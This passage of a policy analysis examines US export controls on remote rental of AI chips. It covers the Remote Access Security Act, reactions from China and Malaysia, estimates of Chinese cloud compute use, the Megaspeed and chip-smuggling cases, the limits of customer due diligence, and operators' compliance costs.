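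### The Remote Access Security Act and other bills

Many advocates think the main gap is in the statute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that US export controls "do not clearly reach the same compute when it is rented remotely". BIS worked around this in November by tying the control to shipments and changes of use, which let it issue a rule without waiting for Congress. But an operator that BIS penalized could still argue in court that renting out a machine is not a transfer.

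The Act would let BIS regulate the rental itself. According to Baker McKenzie, the House bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the government extend controls to remote access if it determines that using an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The largest practical difference might be inside the United States. Section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia, since no export takes place. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the Act as extending the export controls to some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States. Without that change, BIS restricts what a Chinese company can rent in Norway more tightly than what it can rent in the United States.

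The Act would authorize BIS to write rules but would not itself require operators to identify their customers. A future administration that did not want to restrict rentals could leave the power unused. The statutory authority would still be harder to undo than the November rule, which BIS could withdraw as it did the AI Diffusion Rule.

The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, on January 12, 2026, Latham & Watkins reports. The Senate received it and sent it to the Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker. House passage was still the latest step when Tang described the bill's progress ten months later. Supporters of the Senate's own version, S. 3519, include Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Crowell & Moring. IAPS thinks the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure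 services is too narrow and recommends expanding it. A provider outside that definition could rent out the same chips without the new restrictions.

Tang also describes several Senate proposals that deal with the chips themselves. Cotton introduced one such bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department six months after the bill becomes law to require a way of verifying the location of exported AI chips.

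| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, House version (H.R. 2683) | Let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers | Passed by the House; sent to the Senate Banking Committee |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate version (S. 3519) | The same, with its own definition of cloud services | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Chip tracking | Have the Commerce Department track AI chips to detect diversion | Senate proposal in November 2026 |
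| Review of licenses | Let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China | Senate proposal in November 2026 |
| Matching controls | Compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers | Senate proposal in November 2026 |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and the House would have to vote again on the Remote Access Security Act.

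The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, urges more caution. In *AI Export Controls*, it discussed an earlier version of the Act and a bill to let BIS control exports of certain AI systems. It accepted that the two bills would probably hinder foreign adversaries, but expected them also to limit innovation in the United States, and advised lawmakers to weigh the two effects against each other. Remote-access controls could limit innovation if American cloud companies lost foreign customers who help pay for new data centers. Their losses would depend on how narrowly BIS used its new power, which the bill leaves largely to BIS.

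### China and the five named countries

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). *Long-arm jurisdiction* is Beijing's usual term for the United States applying its laws to activity abroad. Guo also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. That complaint is directed at § 744.24, under which a rental contract between a Thai operator and a Chinese customer can require the operator to apply to an American agency.

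The commerce ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. It said the restrictions departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Neither ministry said what China would do. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) emphasizes that both statements came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Trump. They may therefore have been partly an opening position for the talks. The threat adds another risk for operators, because one that drops a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS could be subject to whatever countermeasures Beijing adopts.

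Malaysia has more to lose than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its government cooperated at first. On November 13, before the rule came out, the trade ministry said Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". On November 18, Johari said data-center operators should comply with the new restrictions. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

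By December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS already excludes US-headquartered companies from the five-country license if the sender reports its shipments, so the license affects the investors Anwar wants to protect. Malaysia cannot exempt them, because BIS imposes the requirement on whoever sends the chips. Malaysia can only bargain with Washington or decline to help with enforcement, and BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion.

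Johari's request for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips may be easier to satisfy. BIS should learn from each license application for Malaysia who will receive the chips, and Stan reports that the exclusion for American companies depends on monthly reports. Within a few months, BIS should therefore have a better list of new chip deliveries to Malaysia than Malaysia has. But BIS may not share the list, because exporters treat their customers' names as business secrets.

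Singapore's public comments around that time concerned a particular case. Tang reports that the government confirmed it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Such an investigation relies on Singapore's own law against false declarations and does not commit the country to enforcing § 744.24. The situation is similar in Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where customs officers can check where a server goes, but a rental contract with a Chinese company breaks a US regulation and not necessarily any local law.

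### Where the views part

All sides accept, for different reasons, that companies will have to ask more questions about their customers. They disagree about whether those questions can identify a user who is hiding. The government's approach depends on the questions being able to do so. Industry lawyers and advocates of stricter rules both have doubts, but draw opposite conclusions. If a determined user can fool a careful operator, a company can reasonably argue that BIS should not punish it for being fooled, and Congress can just as reasonably argue that the government should stop relying on the company's assurances.

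The three groups also disagree about how much of a burden the checks impose. Officials say the checks barely affect legitimate trade. Companies cite the staff they need, the delays and the customers they lose, and can also point to licenses required in the five named countries for shipments with no Chinese connection. Advocates of stricter rules would accept a heavier burden in return for more security.

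The remaining dispute is about how far liability should reach. BIS would hold a company responsible for a user several contracts away if the company knew or chose not to know, and it now also makes claims about some rentals from before the rule. Industry would prefer responsibility to stop closer to the company's own customer. Lawler and the senators behind the Act want BIS to have the power to regulate the rental directly, which would shift some of the burden from the server maker to the cloud provider it supplied. China does not accept that an American agency has any authority over a contract between a Thai operator and a company in Shenzhen.

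## Whether customer checks can find a hidden user

Some Chinese users of foreign data centers are easy to find. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, signed a $1.2 billion contract to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200s from a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Together those chips have 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit in § 744.24, and the provider can tell from the name on the contract that it needs a license. A Shenzhen company that rents through a firm with Singaporean directors and a Singaporean bank account is much harder to find. Most of the evidence on whether checks would catch it is indirect and comes from chip smuggling, banking and what a data center's own equipment can record.

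### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that the four major American providers, when asked, would not say what share goes to companies headquartered in China. The US government may not have known either. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was still mapping the rentals.

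Researchers have used public evidence to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies can use remotely. They count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so one B200 counts as roughly 2.3. ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would be more than a third of all the computing power available to these companies, including the chips they own.

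To get this number, ChinaTalk's analyst gave each known project a range of possible sizes, based partly on press reports and Chinese tender documents. A program then picked a random value from each range, added them up and repeated the process many times. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The analyst also multiplied the result by a guessed factor to account for undiscovered access, which is the main way the estimate includes hidden users.

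King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower bounds on how much compute Chinese companies rent. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for leading American AI developers. After further adjustments, about 9 million were left that anyone could rent. This is the upper bound, which assumes Chinese companies rented all of them. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from rentals that journalists and others have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if those reports are accurate.

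The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on public reports of large deals. A companion article in ChinaTalk instead estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached almost the same total, 2.8 million owned and rented chips. This gives some support to the total but is only a weak check on the number of rented chips, since an overestimate of rentals could cancel out an underestimate of smuggling.

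ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of network delays. This seems wrong to me, since the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other but not with the developers in China.

 The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have in fact trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

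### Open customers and customers behind intermediaries

Most of the large rentals behind these estimates were made openly. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance rented under their own names or through partners that reporters could identify, and many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. The rentals were legal, so these customers had little reason to hide. An operator that asks for the customer's ultimate parent will find these companies, which seem to account for most of the computing power counted so far.

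The reported cases that involve an intermediary are much smaller. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account with A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. At $4 per chip-hour, that would pay for one eight-chip server for about five weeks, which would be far below the limit in § 744.24.

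Reuters, which first reported the case in 2024, found it in Chinese tender documents. The university had disclosed the purchase in those documents, which an operator with a Chinese-speaking analyst could have checked. Private companies don't publish tenders, however, so searching tenders can identify universities and state laboratories but not start-ups.

The pattern from before November 2026 may not last. A company that used to rent 2,000 chips openly now needs its supplier to get a license, and might prefer a supplier that doesn't know who it is. How well it can hide depends partly on how much it rents. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 800 H100s cost about $1.4 million a month, which a small company with a generous investor could plausibly pay. A company renting on Tencent's scale has to explain where more than a billion dollars came from. Checks are therefore likely to work best on the biggest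 users and worst on those just above the limit.

### What the checks on Megaspeed found

Suppliers of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation, had many reasons to ask questions. In 2023, Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors and quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of New York Times reporting. Most of the chips came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites $4.6 billion in imports by Megaspeed through 2025 and describes a network of owners who "may have ties" to China.

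Two of these facts match red flags that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in May 2025: the customer had received no advanced chips before October 2022, and its ultimate parent was hard to establish. Megaspeed's funding was another warning sign. Thairath Online, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the company's imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, and that it did not explain who was paying. None of the eleven red flags for advanced chips concerns the source of a customer's money, which is among the first things a bank would ask about.

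In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.

Nvidia also checked where the chips were. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in its place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but not how many chips were there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relates what Bloomberg found afterwards:

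- Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners, and the count was 50,000 too low.
- Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned sales and shipments.

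Some of this could have an innocent explanation. Server makers sell Nvidia's chips inside their own products, so Nvidia may not learn who every final buyer is, and the November imports may have come from a partner's stock. But an inventory check covers only the chips on its list, so an inspector can find all of them and still miss 50,000 that nobody listed.

Even a complete inventory would not have shown Nvidia who was logging in to the chips, which is the question under the November rule. If all the chips had been in their racks in Malaysia, Nvidia would have known only that nobody had smuggled them to China.

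The public record does not establish that Megaspeed diverted chips. On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. The rule does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Megaspeed has denied the allegations. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026), and evidence from it may eventually show where the chips went.

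### Warning signs in two prosecutions

By mid-November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice had counted seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These cases involve smuggled chips rather than rented ones, but they show how suppliers handle warning signs when a buyer lies.

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, with sending H100s and other advanced chips to China. According to an affidavit, the company began in 2022, shortly after BIS introduced the chip controls, and made at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Companies in Hong Kong and China, rather than the forwarders, paid ALX, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

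BIS's lists of red flags include a founding date after October 2022 and a freight forwarder as the destination. But different companies could see different signs. ALX's supplier could look up when ALX was founded, the carriers had the delivery addresses, and ALX's bank knew who was paying. A supplier that asked for proof of payment from the final customer might have connected the signs.

The other case involves a supplier that did check. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over servers that ChinaTalk values at $2.6 billion. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia was the nominal buyer and that the defendants had the servers repackaged and sent on to China. Auditors counting the servers allegedly saw thousands of non-working replicas. The indictment did not charge Supermicro.

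If the allegation is true, the auditors followed BIS's advice to visit the site and still got the wrong answer. Insiders knew what the auditors would look for. The auditors could have run a better test by switching the machines on, or by comparing the building's electricity bill with what that many servers should draw. Chips that report their location would also have exposed the replicas, though not a remote user.

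Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, suppliers, prosecutors and the press missed more than half of the smuggled computing power.

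Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference suggests that some servers reached China without Malaysia recording them as exports there. A hidden user who rents servers remotely would leave no such mismatch, because no server crosses a border.

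### What banks and company agents have learned

Banks and the agents who set up companies have had to identify their customers for decades, and researchers have tested whether they do. The best-known test is a field experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, published as *Global Shell Games* in 2012. International standards call for company-formation agents to establish who really owns a company. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries.

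Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers varied the emails at random to see what affected compliance. Mentioning the international rules did not make agents more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made agents less likely to ask for certified documents. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, contrary to the havens' reputation.

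The result about extra payment is the most worrying for chip rentals, because a customer who cannot rent openly has good reason to offer more than the market price. The reminder's failure is also a problem for BIS, because its guidance consists largely of reminders.

A data-center operator, however, has more chances than a company-formation agent to notice something odd about a customer, and more to lose. The agent sells a cheap product by email and may never hear from the buyer again, while the operator negotiates a contract worth millions, deals with the customer's engineers for months and depends on American suppliers for its next chips. The percentages from 2012 therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast for data centers.

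The experiment is also directly relevant to data centers, because a hidden user may rent through the kind of company these agents sell. If the agent never learned who owned the company, an operator that asks the agent for the owner's name will get nothing useful. The researchers measured only whether agents asked for documents, and some of those documents would have been false.

Large banks have failed to stop money laundering even with full-time compliance departments and government examiners. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024, it admitted that its automated system had left 92 percent of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, unmonitored for about six years. Laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Bank staff had noticed some of the activity and joked about it. The bank knew who many of these customers were, at least on paper,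 but had decided not to pay to monitor what they did.

An operator could make the same mistake by checking a customer carefully at signup and never again. But it could do better than TD Bank at fairly low cost, because a data center with forty large customers has far fewer accounts to watch than a bank with millions.

### What an operator can observe

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for customer checks on computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that cloud providers identify the customers who use the most computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They argued that a high threshold would exempt most customers, and that the government would have to work with industry to identify the warning signs.

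Heim, Egan and several co-authors went further into what providers can see in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A provider already collects a good deal of information for billing and maintenance, and can often tell how much computing a customer does without reading the customer's data. For a § 744.24 check, the main kinds of information would be these:

| What the operator can observe | What it may suggest | What it cannot show |
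|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and from which bank | A funder the customer has not mentioned | Where the payer got the money |
| Network addresses and login times | Where the people using the chips work | Who employs them, or where a relayed connection began |
| Number of chips, hours and power draw | Whether the customer is near the limit | Whether the customer also rents elsewhere |
| Traffic between chips | Training, as opposed to running a finished model | Whom the model is for |
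| Support requests and site visits | Who actually manages the work | Anything, if the customer needs no help |

Payment is probably the most useful of these checks, because a hidden user has to get the money to the operator somehow. If a company with three employees and no products pays $1.4 million a month, the operator can ask for its accounts and the names of its investors. But a bank transfer identifies only the last account the money passed through. An investor in Hong Kong could fund the Singapore firm by an ordinary share purchase, and the operator would see a Singapore company paying its own bills.

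Network addresses are weaker evidence because a user's location doesn't reliably show which company they work for. A login from Shanghai may come from a German carmaker's office, while a restricted company's staff may work in Singapore or connect through an office there. Data volume doesn't help much either. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, the finished model would take about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit connection, and an operator would hardly notice that among a large data center's ordinary traffic.

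An operator can learn more about the work than about the customer from patterns of use. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, constantly exchanging data, while a public chatbot gets busier when its users are awake. In 2022, researchers at MIT released records from their own computing center so that others could build programs to identify different kinds of AI work from processor and memory use. An operator could use such a program to question a customer that claims the recommender exemption while its machines seem to be training a language model. But the designs of recommenders and language models are converging, and a customer that knows about the monitoring can disguise its work by running it somewhat more slowly.

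Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own software, so the operator can see little more than power and network readings. Some newer chips can encrypt a customer's work while it runs, so the operator cannot read it. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this protection, and their contracts may forbid the operator from inspecting their work.

False alarms also limit automatic monitoring. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are hiding a restricted-headquarters company. A program that catches 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce 65 alerts, 16 of them correct. Staff could use the alerts to decide whom to question, and could investigate all 65 customers. But if the operator cut off everyone the program flagged, it would lose about three legitimate customers for every one that was hiding a restricted company.

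The operator's follow-up questions matter more than the alert. A nominee can supply a genuine registration certificate and director's passport, but it is harder to pose convincingly as an AI company. A business that needs 800 H100s should have job advertisements, investors, engineers who can discuss their work, and perhaps customers of its own. The operator can ask for a call with the technical team, which would be expensive for a shell company to fake.

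Information from other operators would also help, because no operator can see how much a customer rents from the others. This is one reason Egan and Heim wanted the government to receive reports. ChinaTalk similarly argues that without some customer-identification requirement, the government cannot tell how well its controls are working. Under the November rule, BIS will receive license applications, but only from operators that have already recognized a restricted customer.

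The hardest user to find may not need a nominee. A Singapore company with real offices and its own engineers could rent 1,000 H100s, train a model and hand it to a partner in Hangzhou under a private agreement. The word "for" in the rule seems to cover that arrangement, but every document the operator checked would be true, and the login records would match them. To discover the partner, the operator would need to see that agreement or hear about it from someone inside the Singapore company.

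## What the checks cost and who pays

Meeting a customer's engineers or asking a nominee for its accounts takes staff time. Neither BIS's announcement of the November rule nor the rule's summary gives a cost for the required due diligence.

### What a burden estimate counts

The Paperwork Reduction Act obliges US agencies to estimate how long their forms take the public to complete. BIS's figures for another chip rule show how little such an estimate covers. In April 2026 BIS gave chip designers until December 31 to apply for "approved" status, according to the Federal Register. PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* lists the extra work BIS expected from the extension:

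| Filing | Extra filings | Extra hours | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an advisory opinion | 75 | 38 | About 30 minutes |
| Approved chip designer | 20 | 385 | About 19 hours |
| Electronic export record | 100 | 5 | 3 minutes |

BIS counts license applications under the same paperwork approval as requests for opinions, and has usually estimated that an application also takes about half an hour. That is plausible for an applicant who already has the answers, but finding them is the expensive part of applying for a remote-access license. The Johor operator's search for the robot company's parent, for example, covered four jurisdictions.

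BIS expected 5,002 respondents to spend a total of 8,945 hours a year writing letters to explain planned technology exports, at a monetary cost of $0, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Bureau Reviews Export Tech Explanation Form*. The $0 excludes the value of respondents' time because agencies list hours separately from spending on things like fees and equipment. At $100 an hour, the letters would cost exporters about $900,000 a year.

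An estimate made this way for § 744.24 would include the license application. It would mostly leave out the work an operator does on customers who turn out not to need a license, because the operator keeps the records of that work and doesn't submit them to the government.

BIS also did not have to study the rule's effect on small businesses. Agencies must do that only for rules that require notice and comment, which export controls do not. Even if BIS had done such a study, it would have covered only small companies with a place of business in the United States, which many foreign operators do not have.

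When the Treasury Department required banks in 2016 to identify the owners of their corporate customers as part of due diligence, it estimated the cost at more than $1 billion over ten years. On November 19, 2026, the day the chip rule took effect, it proposed relaxing that requirement. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), banks would decide when to verify owners based on risk, instead of doing so for every new account by default.

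The timing is awkward because BIS credits the Treasury with helping to write the chip rule. The two policies may still be consistent, since banks open far more accounts than data centers do and most of those accounts are harmless. But if the Treasury adopts the proposal, a customer's US bank account will give an operator weaker evidence that anyone has checked who owns the company.

### The 2024 proposal as a comparison

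The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for American cloud providers would have created much more paperwork. According to Rapa and Evans, a provider's certification to the department would have had to include how it verifies identities, what resources it uses to detect malicious activity, the number and location of its customers and of their foreign owners, a list of all its foreign resellers, and how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. The provider would also have had to hand over its written program, and those of its resellers, within ten days of a request. A new provider would have had to certify before giving any foreign customer an account.

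Rapa and Evans expected this to "require resources and lead time" but gave no dollar figure. The proposal also gave providers ways to save money. A provider could stop verifying a customer once it had established that the customer and all its owners were US persons. It could also apply for an exemption from the identification program if it ran a good enough program against abuse of its service.

Under the November rule, an operator with a dozen resellers has to guess how much checking is enough, and may pay for more than it needs. A provider following the 2024 proposal would at least have known when its checks were complete.

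### What each task costs the Johor operator

The Johor operator's reseller wants to rent 400 H100s. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the contract would bring in $1,000 an hour, or $8.76 million a year. This rate and the prices below are assumptions, but they show which tasks are expensive.

If a lawyer spends 20 hours tracing a customer's owners at $400 an hour, the search costs $8,000. The reseller's rent would cover that in eight hours. For a customer renting a single eight-chip server, the same search would cost nearly 5 percent of the roughly $175,000 the server brings in each year, which is a good reason to cap small accounts. Some of these costs recur, because owners change and the EAR require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years.

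Counting chips is cheap when customers rent whole machines, because the operator already knows which machines each customer has. It takes more work when customers share a pool of machines, because the operator has to adapt its billing software to record simultaneous use across linked sites. An operator that has bought other companies may have several billing systems that do not exchange data.

Changing a contract can cost more than researching the customer. The Johor operator wants the right to inspect the reseller's records, and the reseller may want a lower price in return. A 1 percent discount would cost the operator $87,600 a year, about eleven times as much as the ownership search.

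The operator's position is worse if it has promised the chips to a customer for several years. An operator that ends such a contract in February 2027 for lack of a US license could owe damages unless the contract excuses it when the law changes, and the parties could dispute whether "the law" includes an American regulation. If the operator borrowed money to buy the chips and promised the rent to the lender, it would have to renegotiate the loan too.

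Keeping restricted-headquarters customers in separate data centers, as Morrison Foerster suggests, is likely to be the most expensive precaution, because sharing chips among customers is part of what makes a cloud cheap. Suppose those customers never need more than 700 H100s at once, everyone else never needs more than 2,500, and the two groups' busy hours differ enough that a shared site can serve both with 2,800. Two unlinked sites would need 3,200 in total. At $25,000 per chip, the extra 400 would cost $10 million, before any spending on buildings or power. An operator whose customers all rent fixed blocks of machines would not face this extra chip cost, since it could not share the chips anyway.

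### Waiting for a license

BIS does not charge for a license, so the main burden of applying is the delay. In fiscal 2023, BIS handled about 38,000 applications and took an average of 38 days on each. According to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing shortly after the Trump administration took office in 2025, and the pause lasted for months.

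BIS also processed fewer licenses in 2025 as a whole. A person familiar with its operations told Transport Topics that the causes were a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. The lower total therefore does not prove that BIS processed each application more slowly. BIS's reports for 2024 and 2025 were still unpublished at the time, which makes it hard for an operator to predict how long a license will take.

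The November rule would not necessarily overwhelm the agency. One application for each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-center projects would add about 0.3 percent to the 2023 caseload. These applications would be harder to review than average, though, because an officer has to assess the customers as well as the chips.

For the Johor operator, waiting could easily cost more than all its research. If the reseller insists on all 400 chips or none, the operator loses $912,000 in rent over a 38-day delay and $2.16 million over 90 days, the time the EAR generally allow for resolving an application. The reseller might agree to start with the 257 chips that the operator can safely supply without a license, which would leave 143 idle and reduce the 90-day loss to about $772,000. These figures assume that nobody else wants the chips. If a European company would take them the same week, the operator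 would lose very little.

### Large providers, small operators and resellers

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* identifies data-center operators, exporters of computing components and chip fabricators as the companies that most need to update their compliance procedures. Some of these companies can afford the updates far more easily than others.

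A large American cloud company already employs export lawyers and screens its customers against sanctions lists. Adding five specialists at $200,000 each would cost it $1 million a year, a trivial part of its revenue. The Johor operator would earn at most $43.8 million a year from renting out all its 2,000 H100s, and the same team would cost 2.3 percent of that. It would probably hire one person instead, for about 0.5 percent. Small operators can also hire outside auditors, but they have fewer customers to spread the cost over than a large rival, which has thousands.

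The exclusion from the five-country license gives American companies another advantage, because the reports it requires do not delay deliveries the way license applications do.

Resellers may have the most to lose in proportion to what they earn. Suppose the Singapore reseller rents each chip for $2.50 an hour and charges its users $2.75. Its margin on 400 chips is $100 an hour, or $876,000 a year if it keeps them all busy, and it has to pay its staff from that. An independent audit costing $50,000 would take almost 6 percent of the margin. Giving the operator its users' names is free, but the operator could then offer those users a price of $2.60. Some operators will probably decide that resellers are more trouble than they are worth and sell directly.

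### Buyers in the five countries

For local buyers in the five countries, the main burden is waiting for their supplier's license. The rule's summary does not mention an exemption for small orders. A commercial operator can raise its prices to recover the cost of a delay, but a Brazilian university whose research grant expires in June may lose the servers. The university could instead rent from an American company's data center in São Paulo and get the research done, but it would still be paying rent after the grant ran out.

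These buyers also cannot tell how long the requirement will last. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not set out its evidence country by country. It also raises the question of how much of the diversion BIS could have prevented by enforcing its existing controls. That question matters for cost because a license requirement makes every honest buyer in Brazil wait, while an investigation costs money mainly for the government and the company under suspicion. But investigators have to know where to look, and BIS will learn from the license applications who is buying.

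### Conflicts with foreign law

An operator can run into legal trouble at home by asking the questions BIS wants answered. Parker Poe warned about European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in connection with the affiliates rule, but operators tracing parent companies for § 744.24 need much of the same information.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only some of the information an operator would collect. It protects people, so it usually does not apply to the name of a customer's parent company. It does apply to the names of individual shareholders and the addresses from which engineers log in, and the operator needs a legal ground for collecting them. The operator cannot cite the US rule as a legal obligation, because that ground covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. It would have to argue that its legitimate interest in the information outweighs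 the individual's interest in privacy. That argument may well succeed for the owner of a company that wants 800 H100s, but the operator would need a separate justification for sending the owner's name to a US agency.

European law has also made ownership information harder to find. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the public's general right to look up companies' individual owners, and several countries closed their registers. Operators that could once check a register now often have to ask the customer and judge whether the documents it provides are genuine.

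China's law conflicts more directly with the November rule. It forbids organizations to help carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese companies, and it lets the injured company sue in a Chinese court. A Chinese customer that loses the use of chips in Johor because BIS refused a license could try to sue, but the court would have to find that the rule is discriminatory under the Chinese law.

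How much this matters depends on what the operator has in China. A Norwegian company with no Chinese assets could probably ignore a judgment from Hangzhou, but a Singapore company with an office in Shanghai could not. The Singapore company could be sued in China if it obeyed BIS and lose its chip supply if it did not. It can reduce the conflict by applying for a license instead of dropping the customer at once, since an approval would satisfy both sides.

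### Lost sales and other chips

Losing one large contract can cost a provider far more than the checks do. A provider that lost an agreement like Tencent's $1.2 billion rental in Japan would lose 150,000 times the cost of the $8,000 ownership search. How much operators and chipmakers actually lose depends on whether they can find other customers.

Losing a customer can be expensive when the seller cannot sell the same product to someone else. After the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, the company reported a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. But Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, while the H100s and B200s in a Malaysian data center suit customers anywhere, so an operator that loses a Chinese tenant can offer the same machines to a bank.

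Supply seemed tight enough in 2026 to make that realistic. BIS's January rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires exporters to certify that US buyers have enough of the chip and that making it for China will not use up foundry capacity needed for similar or better chips that US buyers want. BIS would have had little reason to impose those conditions if chips had been plentiful.

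Some evidence supports the claim that the licensing burden drives buyers away from American products. Imran Khalid's commentary *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites an August survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. Among member firms with long-delayed licenses, 82 percent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. But the council surveyed sellers, who benefit from saying so, and they make many kinds of products, some of which, such as industrial machinery, are easier to replace than large orders of advanced chips like the B200.

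Nvidia's chips are hard to replace mainly because other countries make so few comparable ones. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's AI chips would supply only about 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia's. McGuire supports export controls, and his year-old forecast may have missed new Chinese factories. But even if Huawei made three times as many chips as he expected, most would probably go to buyers in China, who have been short of computing power for years.

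Malaysia came close to trying the alternative to US chips. In May 2025, the week after BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of them by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in the country.

A Chinese company that loses its rental in Johor may be able to keep using American chips by splitting its order among several operators, buying H200s under the January rule if BIS and Beijing allow it, or renting in Virginia. If it rents in Virginia, the Malaysian operator pays for the checks and loses the customer to an American data center.

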